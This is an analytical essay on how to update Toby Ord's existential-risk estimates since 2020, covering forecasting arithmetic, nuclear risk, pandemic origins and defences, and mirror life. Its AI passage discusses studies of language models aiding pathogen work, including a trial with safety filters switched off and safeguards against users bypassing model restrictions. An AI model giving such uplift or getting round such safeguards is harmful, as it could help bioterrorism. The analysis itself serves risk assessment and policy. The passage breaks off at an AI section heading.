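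Carlsmith also warns against taking old numbers too seriously. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later 1 in 10⁴⁰. Under the martingale bound, she should have been almost certain never to make such a jump, but neither number was a considered belief. A forecaster who holds down her new estimate to match an earlier, mistaken one repeats the mistake. He advises admitting the error and moving straight to the better estimate.

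However, as with any evidential change, she should correct the old figure too. Suppose the forecaster who gave the technology an 80% chance of arriving, and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it did, puts the risk at 9% when it arrives. She had planned to raise her estimate from 4% to 5%. If the other four points reflect a causal change since her first forecast, they are part of the increase. But if she has merely realised that the 5% should have been 9% all along, then her original estimate should have been 7.2%, and the risk has risen by a quarter. If she left the 4% uncorrected, she would report that the risk had more than doubled.

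## Nuclear weapons and great-power conflict since 2020

Nuclear war makes up a small part of Ord's total, at 1 in 1,000 over a hundred years, but most of the news about it since 2020 has been bad. How far that news should raise the existential risk depends on which part of the danger it affects, because the risk is a product of three factors:

existential risk = chance that a nuclear war starts × chance that it becomes very large × chance that a very large war ends civilisation

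| Development since 2020 | Factor it mainly affects | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats | Start | Up, most of all in 2022 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Start | Unclear |
| Expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals | Size, and to some extent start | Up |
| China's build-up | Size and start | Up |
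| Less money for arms-control work | Start and size, slowly | Up |
| Talks between China, Russia and the United States, November 2026 | Start | Slightly down at most |

None of these developments directly changes the third factor, although much larger arsenals eventually could.

### The war in Ukraine

In *The Precipice*, Ord called it almost unthinkable that great powers would fight one another this decade. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, there were calls for a no-fly zone, which could have led to American and Russian forces shooting at each other. Ord recalls threats of devastating retaliation from both sides and steps to raise the readiness of nuclear forces. He thinks the danger stayed below that of the Cuban missile crisis and had eased by 2024, but was still much worse than anyone had expected when he wrote the book.

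Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in public competitions, collected estimates from eight forecasters between 6 and 10 March 2022 of the risk that a well-informed person in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. They gave a 0.067% chance to a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, an 18% chance that a weapon would then hit London, a 25% chance that the person would fail to leave in time, and a 78% chance that they would die if still there. The product is about 24 in a million.

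By October, Ukraine was advancing and Russia was calling up more troops. Samotsvety (2022) repeated the exercise with seven forecasters. The first step was now Russia using any nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Each row below gives the chance that events reach that step.

| | March, within a month | October, up to a month per step | October, up to a year per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | no estimate | 5.3% | 16% |
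| Nuclear war spreads beyond Ukraine (in March, a Russia–NATO exchange that kills someone) | 0.067% | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 0.012% | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The danger seems to have roughly doubled between March and October, but individual forecasts differed by far more than a factor of two. Estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. A reader who checked the answers for consistency found that four of the seven forecasters failed at least two of his three tests. In October, Samotsvety's direct estimate of the chance of a strike on London was 0.066%, more than three times the figure it got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to one. In late March, the nuclear expert Peter Scoblic had given a heavily hedged 5% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month, about 75 times Samotsvety's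 figure.

Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the October forecast, suspected that his March estimate had broken the martingale condition by not allowing for how much the danger might grow. Other members replied that the March forecast covered only March. They were right, because the condition applies to successive forecasts of the same event, and a strike in October is a different event from a strike in March.

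On 19 October the group called its estimates out of date and said its uncertainty had gone down a bit. Russia used no nuclear weapon within the month or the year. This does not show that the forecasters were too alarmed, since a 16% chance of use implies an 84% chance of no use. Their individual estimates for the year ranged from 0.5% to 42%, so a year without use was only 1.7 times as probable under the lowest estimate as under the highest. Someone who gave all seven estimates equal weight would have started at 19% and, after a year without use, should have lowered her estimate for another equally dangerous year to about 17%.

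A larger fall in the estimated risk would need better evidence than the passing of time. One of the forecasters pointed to such evidence in October 2022, noting that Ukraine had already crossed Russia's stated red lines by raiding the Russian region of Belgorod and striking Crimea, and that Russia had not responded with nuclear weapons. In near-miss terms, these were triggers that did not escalate, and they gave some evidence of how Russia decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

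A less dramatic forecast from that spring may have come true. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gave a 30% chance that Russia would decide to move nuclear warheads to Belarus. Both governments have since repeatedly claimed that Russia has moved warheads there, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which presents the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly assessment.

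### What experts expect by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists on nuclear risk. The specialists estimated the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity, is about 80 times higher.

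| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the American public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Comparing this survey with older ones does not show a clear rise in the risk. In 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. In 2015, 50 experts gave a median 5% chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more people than the Second World War within 25 years. The experts surveyed in 2024 also gave 5%, but for a much smaller death toll and a slightly shorter period, which is compatible with no change in expert opinion.

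The superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the months after the invasion, their median probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1.8%, or about 0.06% a year. In 2024 they gave about 0.05% a year to nuclear weapons killing 10 million people. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the second figure should be larger. The superforecasters may have become less worried between the two studies, but a difference this small could easily be noise. Ezra Karger, who worked on both studies, has acknowledged that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

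The survey is more useful for its conditional forecasts, which show how much particular events would change the experts' estimated probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

| Event by 2030 | Median expert's probability | Multiplies the estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 |
| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 |
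| 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 |
| 500 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 |

Suppose one forecaster holds the median view on Taiwan. She is at 5% now and would go to 11.5% if China invaded. For the two possibilities to average 5%, she must go down to 2.8% if 2030 arrives without an invasion. That is a fall of more than two-fifths, whereas Laplace's rule gave a fall of only 7% for six years without nuclear war. For someone with these views, peace around Taiwan is much better evidence than the mere absence of a nuclear attack. (As with LEAP's forecasts, the multipliers show what an event would reveal, not necessarily what it would cause.)

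India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. SIPRI reports that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. The experts had thought a serious clash fairly likely, so this one should not have surprised them much. A clash with 500 deaths would have raised the median expert's estimate from 5% to 7% and left the median superforecaster's unchanged. An attack on such bases is more alarming than a border skirmish, but the restraint that followed is some evidence that the barriers to escalation work.

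Russia's use of the Oreshnik, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, creates a different danger. Each time Russia launches one, anyone tracking it in flight has to guess which kind it carries and could guess wrong. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026.

### The end of New START

The 2010 New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a legal cap for the first time in more than fifty years. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits.

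The expiry should probably change an estimate less than this suggests, because the treaty had been weakening for years. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, and that the Russian offer would have involved no verification. When Ord wrote his book, the treaty was due to expire in 2021 and President Trump intended to let it lapse. President Biden extended it, so it lasted five years longer than Ord had reason to expect. A forecaster who starts from Ord's 2020 estimate and adds the full effect of losing the treaty is probably counting some of that effect twice.

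Without the treaty, both countries seem poised to deploy more weapons even if they reach a political agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. But on the day the treaty expired, they agreed to restore the high-level military contact that had lapsed in 2021. More weapons would make a war larger, while better contact makes an accidental one less likely, so a forecaster should judge the size and likelihood of a war separately.

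### Warheads and the size of a war

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), has the latest full count. In January 2026 the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The usable stockpile was about 130 larger than in the previous year's estimate, but part of the increase came from a reassessment of Russia's forces and may reflect new information about existing warheads rather than additional ones.

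In 2024 Ord expected stockpiles to start growing after decades of decline. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber the dismantled ones. The expiry of New START ended the official declarations that made American and Russian deployments easier to count, so forecasters may be slower to notice an increase.

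China's arsenal has grown fastest, from about 200 warheads in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times, to about 620. The extra 420 equal about 4% of the world's usable warheads. If China passes 1,000 by 2030, it will still have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States, which together hold 83% of the usable total. On numbers alone, China's build-up has so far added little to the size of the largest possible war, though it has made a war between China and the United States potentially much worse.

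The way China keeps its weapons may matter more than their number. It has traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may now have up to 34 deployed. It has also loaded missiles into three large silo fields and is developing an early-warning system. If these changes assure China's leaders that their forces would survive a first strike, they will have less reason to fire early in a crisis. But keeping warheads ready to launch on warning also makes a false alarm more dangerous, so the changes could raise or lower the chance of war. The build-up has also given advocates in the United States an argument for deploying more American weapons.

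Smaller arsenals are growing too. France's president ordered an increase in March 2026, and North Korea may have assembled around 60 warheads, with material for at least 30 more. The spread of weapons among more rivals probably affects the chance that a war starts more than the small addition to the total does.

Fewer people are now paid to work against these trends. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field, and Ord says experts had to leave for other careers. The Federation of American Scientists describes later cuts at the US State Department. These losses leave fewer people able to draft or verify a treaty when governments want one, though they do not immediately make war more likely. Ord credits work in this field with helping to persuade the US government to create New START.

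### Talks between the three largest nuclear powers

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February 2026 to discuss a wider treaty, and the Americans planned a similar meeting with China the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). China had until then refused to join three-way negotiations. Its last formal arms-control meeting with the United States was in November 2023, and it declined another because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026, American and Chinese officials also met quietly to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

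On 19 November 2026, presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. The presidents affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but the five original nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. Governments evidently make such statements whether or not relations are about to collapse, so this one is weak evidence of lower risk, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

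The Arms Control Association editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the outcome useful but woefully insufficient. It notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In the 2024 expert survey, too, a summit between adversaries was one of the events that would not have changed the median respondent's forecast. Xi's published remarks may be better evidence, because they did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts.

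The dialogue would justify a larger update if it produced something the experts thought effective. They gave a 15% chance that all nuclear-armed states would join a secure network for communicating in a crisis, and the median expert thought such a network would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. If the dialogue doubled the chance of a network to 30%, for example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 5% should lower it to 4.8%.

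### Whether a very large war would end civilisation

Hunger could kill more people in a nuclear war than the explosions. Burning cities would send up soot, and any that reached the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, could dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests across the world. To predict how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, modellers must estimate how many cities would burn, how much soot each fire would make, what share of it would reach the stratosphere and how far harvests would fall. Errors in these estimates multiply. If a modeller's first three figures are each twice a critic's, the modelled soot cloud is eight times as large.

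No experiment can settle how much smoke a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere or how many people would then starve. Critics of the gloomier models mostly doubt that modern cities, with so much concrete, would burn as fiercely as those models assume, and they expect more of the smoke to stay low and wash out in rain. Defenders reply that smoke from large forest fires has reached the stratosphere. The death toll also depends on what survivors do, because a bad harvest kills far more people if trade stops than if countries share grain and feed less of it to animals.

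Settling them might still leave the existential risk uncertain. Ord, like ÓhÉigeartaigh, doubts that a nuclear war would cause extinction. He says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. This is one reason his estimate was only 1 in 1,000. But nuclear winter was itself a late and unexpected discovery, so scientists may have missed something else.

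Ord's reassurance also applies only to present arsenals, and he warns that they may grow much larger. An increase of 130 usable warheads in a year, a little over 1%, is too small to weaken that reassurance much. Doubling the number of warheads would not necessarily double the soot, because many of the extra ones might be aimed at missile silos far from any city. But if arsenals grew several times over, a war could far exceed anything in the models that now offer some comfort.

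### A worked update

The figures below are invented, though the first column is chosen to match Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. A "very large" war is one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and all probabilities are over a hundred years.

| | 2020 | Yearly chance of war doubles for ten years | Century's chance of war doubles | The same, with the other two factors up by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
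| A nuclear war starts | 20% | 21.8% | 40% | 40% |
| It becomes very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 27.5% |
| A very large war ends civilisation | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.2% |
| **Chance of a very large war** | 5% | 5.4% | 10% | 11% |
| **Existential risk** | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.24% |

A dangerous decade hardly changes the century's risk if the danger then returns to its old level. To double the century's chance of war, the yearly chance has to rise from 0.22% to 0.51% and stay there. The chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity would then rise from 5% to 10%, which would be terrible, and the existential risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Even in the last column, Ord's total for all causes would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points.

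The existential figure stays small because of the 2%, which is the least certain number in the table. If a forecaster raised it to 10%, her existential estimate would be 1% with the century's chance of war doubled. Her figure for 2020 would also rise, to 0.5%, because this would be an evidential change.

The calculation leaves out how hostility between great powers increases other risks, an effect Ord put at more than a percentage point. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, for forecasters worried about AI, a declared war of at least a year between two major powers by 2030 was one of the events that would most change their estimate of the risk from AI. If worse relations since 2020 have increased the effect Ord described by a tenth, they have added about as much to the total risk as a doubling of the risk from nuclear war itself.

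## Pandemics and biotechnology since 2020

Ord attributed much more existential risk to biology than to nuclear war. He put the risk over a hundred years at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones, so nearly all the biological risk in his estimates comes from pathogens that people make or alter. Covid-19 was the worst pandemic in a century, but it is relevant to that risk mainly because of what it revealed about laboratories and governments.

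### How surprising the pandemic was

A pandemic of this size should not have surprised anyone who knew the historical record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. For the 182 with a known death toll, they calculated intensity (deaths per year as a share of world population) and fitted a curve to the results. At high intensities the curve falls slowly, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. They used the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019 to estimate how often severe epidemics should occur today.

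| Epidemic at least as intense as | Deaths per year per 1,000 people | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 0.33 | 59 years |
| Covid without restrictions, if deaths had been eight times higher | 2.63 | 209 years |
| The 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 400 years |

The curve and the count of outbreaks both exclude Covid. The estimates imply a 16% chance of an epidemic as intense as Covid in any ten years. If the true rate were twice as high, the chance would be 29%, so Covid was nearly twice as likely to occur under the higher rate. A forecaster who gave the higher rate a 20% chance before Covid should now give it 32%, which raises the rate she expects by about a tenth.

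Her estimate of the risk of extinction from disease should move even less. In a conference abstract from earlier in 2021, Marani and colleagues extended their analysis to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated that one would occur at least every 12,000 years on average. That is at least 0.8% a century, about 80 times Ord's figure for natural pandemics. The two are compatible if no more than about one such pandemic in 80 would end civilisation for good, but nobody has good evidence for that fraction, and Covid provided none. The estimate also extrapolates the curve to about ninety times the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, and does not appear in the published paper.

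Natural pandemics may be growing more frequent. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases have emerged faster as people have altered the environment. If the rate tripled, an epidemic like that of 1918 would come every 127 years instead of every 400. This would be a causal change in the risk, and grave for public health, but tripling Ord's 1 in 10,000 estimate of existential risk from natural pandemics would add only 0.02 percentage points.

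### Where the virus came from

Covid may be much more informative about laboratory accidents, if one caused it. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split on whether one did. Two surveys from the same year put the probability well below 50%. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists in 47 countries, who gave a research-related accident an average probability of 21%. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 superforecasters gave it 25% after ten weeks of discussion, though ten of them thought it the most likely explanation.

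Later evidence has not settled the matter. In June 2025, a panel of 27 scientists convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the available evidence favours an animal origin. However, the panel lacked much of the information it needed to assess the alternatives, and WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration (WHO, 2025).

NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that specialists in pandemic origins are much less divided than the American intelligence agencies. One of them, Michael Worobey, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a laboratory virus would produce a first cluster of cases at the Wuhan market. Before using that figure as a likelihood ratio, a forecaster needs to ask how investigators found the early cases. If they looked mainly around the market, a cluster there would be unsurprising whatever the origin.

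US intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory theory, quotes a January 2025 memo in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related incident. The CIA did so with low confidence, and four other agencies still favoured an animal origin. The US government released more documents in June 2026, but Çebi Demir (2026) reports in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies had still reached no definitive conclusion.

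A forecaster can update without knowing whether Covid came from a laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before Covid she expected laboratories to start a pandemic of this size once a century, and gave that estimate the same weight as having seen one case in 100 years. Seven years later, the rate is two cases in 107 years if Covid came from a laboratory and one in 107 if it did not. Her new estimate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the probability she gives each origin.

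| Chance that Covid came from a laboratory | Laboratory pandemics per year | Change from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93% | −7% |
| 20% | 1.12% | +12% |
| 50% | 1.40% | +40% |
| 100% | 1.87% | +87% |

If research accidents accounted for a quarter of Ord's 1 in 30, the update at 20% would add 0.1 percentage points to the existential risk, and the update at 50% would add 0.3. Both increases are probably too large for a forecaster who starts from Ord's figures, because he already believed that pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise. The change also comes from new evidence about a risk that already existed in 2020, so the forecaster should raise her figure for that year as well.

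Ackerman and colleagues found that 42% of the experts they surveyed would think a laboratory accident more likely to cause the next pandemic if COVID-19 were proven to have come from a laboratory. Another 11% would think an accident less likely to do so, perhaps because they expect that laboratories would become more careful.

### Defences against the next pandemic

In his 2020 estimate, Ord assumed that frightening events would provoke a serious response, so the response to Covid tests that assumption. In 2024 he listed reasons for both hope and disappointment, and governments' actions since then have given several more reasons for each.

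| Development | Effect on the risk | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccines within a year | Down | Both causal and evidential |
| Better sequencing, air filtration and ultraviolet light | Down, where people install them | Causal |
| Poor performance of health agencies, and fading political unity | Up | Mostly evidential |
| WHO pandemic agreement, 2025 | Slightly down | Causal |
| US withdrawal from WHO, 2026 | Up | Causal |
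| US cuts to mRNA vaccine research, 2025 | Up | Causal |
| US pause on risky pathogen research, 2025 | Down | Causal |

The best news was how quickly Covid vaccines were developed. When Ord wrote his book, developing a vaccine typically took decades and had never taken less than ten years. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least two years, but several quite different ones were ready within one. When a disease spreads too easily for changes in behaviour to stop it, other measures mostly delay infections until a vaccine arrives, and they now need to do so for less time.

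Ord is also enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. A laboratory using it on a patient with an unexplained illness in 2019 could have discovered a new relative of the SARS virus. Regular samples from waste water or airport air could reveal a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms, because its genetic sequence would become more common at an exponential rate. Clean indoor air protects people even before anyone detects an outbreak. Covid spread surprisingly little on aircraft, which filter their air well, and far-ultraviolet light may kill airborne germs without harming skin or eyes. These defences work against both natural and engineered pathogens and require little from the public, but they protect only the places that have installed them.

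On the other side, Ord had expected a clear danger to unite people, and the pandemic did so for a few months before the response split along existing political lines. He had also thought very highly of WHO and the CDC, the American public health agency, and thought both fell short of his expectations. Specialists had expected governments to overspend on preparedness for a while and then lose interest, but spending was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States. This weaker-than-expected response is the clearest reason for a forecaster who starts with Ord's figure to raise it.

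International co-operation has since strengthened in some ways and weakened in others. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement that commits them to work more closely on prevention and on access to vaccines. The agreement could not open for signature until they had negotiated an annex on the most contested part, the terms on which countries share pathogen samples and receive vaccines in return. The United States took no part. President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and when this took effect a year later, WHO lost its largest donor.

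American research policy has changed too. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest Covid vaccines. In May, Trump had ordered a pause in federally funded "gain-of-function" research that could make pathogens dangerously more infectious or deadly, until officials wrote a stricter policy. Ord had complained in 2024 that such research was continuing much as before, so the pause is a real change. But it did not cover private laboratories or most work abroad, and its lasting effect depends on the policy that replaces it.

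Nobody has measured the combined effect of these developments. If better technology cut Ord's 1 in 30 risk by a tenth and weaker institutions raised the remaining risk by a tenth, the total would go from 3.33% to 3.30%. A forecaster could get the rise or fall she expected by doubling one of these effects, which is probably why Ord called the picture mixed.

### How AI could change the risk

Very few people want to cause a pandemic, and most of those who do lack the skill. Ord worries that language models will give more people the ability, making it more likely that one of them also wants to. He thinks this would speed up an existing trend, since biological techniques already spread quickly from leading laboratories to more modest ones.

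The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered as follows.

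| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies to stop users from bypassing their models' restrictions, and a legal requirement that synthetic DNA sellers screen customers and orders. By these figures, they would remove about 90% of the added risk. They work less well if anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its restrictions, so the institute's discussion of safeguards includes requiring companies to keep the most advanced models closed.

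Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who had planned to follow the experts' conditional forecast should then have raised their estimate fivefold.

A later panel apparently did not raise its forecast to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a study for which the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. Their median probability for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage without killing 100,000 people. The two panels were different groups, so this doesn't show that anyone failed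 to update as they had said they would. But the 1.5% was probably too high as a response to the test alone. It is hard to see why a good score on a test should raise the risk more than half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. The earlier experts may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced greatly in every respect, whereas o3 passed the test in a world that was otherwise much the same.

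GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiple by a different method, which combines historical cases with expert judgement. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also performed well in a study of operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. A global catastrophe would kill about 400 times as many people, so existential risk need not rise sixfold as well.

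### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help people do laboratory work, which tests on a computer can't establish. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on basic tasks of the kind involved in building a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

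Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models did seem to help a little with the intermediate steps. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

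For tasks done on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. A novice in the laboratory must also keep samples sterile and judge whether cells look healthy, and may not notice a model's mistakes. In the trial, the models often proposed incorrect genetic sequences and materials.

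Forecasters had expected the AI to help much more. Parry and colleagues report a median prediction of 27% success with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, while the virologists predicted 40% and 30%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

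### Why the result says little about newer models

That fall may be too large, because the trial was less informative than its size suggests. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance of finding no significant difference was therefore 64% if AI doubled the odds and about 95% if it made no difference, so this finding favours "no difference" over a doubling by a ratio of about 1.5. The exact counts, with the AI group slightly behind, are better evidence, but they raise that ratio to only about 2.4.

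The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the trial a forecaster gave a 30% chance that the models of mid-2025 doubled a novice's odds. She thinks today's models almost certainly double the odds if the older models did (95%), and have a 50% chance of doing so if the older models did not. Her probability that today's models double the odds is therefore 64%. If the trial halves her probability for the older models to 15%, her probability for today's models falls only to 57%. The more she thinks AI has improved since 2025, the less the trial should change her estimate for today's models.

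Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and none of the specialised biological software that has appeared since. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes agents that may increasingly run several such tools in sequence, from planning an experiment to operating automated equipment. If so, a novice's clumsiness would matter less than it did in the trial. (The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, by providing a laboratory and materials and by simplifying some of the tasks.)

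AI developers set thresholds of biological capability at which they add safeguards, and they began adding these safeguards before the trial's results appeared. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. These decisions show that the companies could no longer demonstrate that their models were safe, which is weaker than evidence that the models were dangerous.

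Tests of stronger models in 2026 have not removed the doubt. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about fixing laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54%. Leading models far outscore virologists on the test that o3 passed, but neither test measures what a novice could do in a laboratory. A repeat of the trial with current models would be much more useful. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expect about 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. If 25% did so, against 5% without AI, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

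### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world, a danger that had received almost no public attention. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same hand for each main type, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite hand for each. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to such a bacterium, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

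Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. Several of the scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves. Researchers, funders and policymakers discussed the proposal at several meetings in 2025. The main disagreement is about where research should stop, because mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs, but the techniques for making them could also bring a whole mirror organism closer.

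The discovery is evidential, since mirror life was just as dangerous in 2020 as in 2024. Ord's total already includes 1 in 30 for human-made risks that nobody had foreseen, so a forecaster who adds mirror life to the biological risks should consider subtracting it from that allowance. The response to the discovery is causal, since it can change the risk itself. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, without a warning, there was a 20% chance of someone creating mirror bacteria this century and a 5% chance that creating them would lead to existential catastrophe, which makes the risk 1%. If the warning has cut the chance of anyone creating them to 5%, the risk is now 0.25%. On these invented figures, the warning has lowered the risk by 0.75 percentage points, even though she only learned of the danger in 2024.

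## Artificial intelligence since 2020

In 2024 Ord found it unclear whether the risk from AI, the largest in his 2020 table, had risen or fallen. He thought the move from game-playing programs to language models had good and bad effects, racing between companies had raised the risk, and better governance had lowered it. All three factors have changed since then.

### Ord's three reasons

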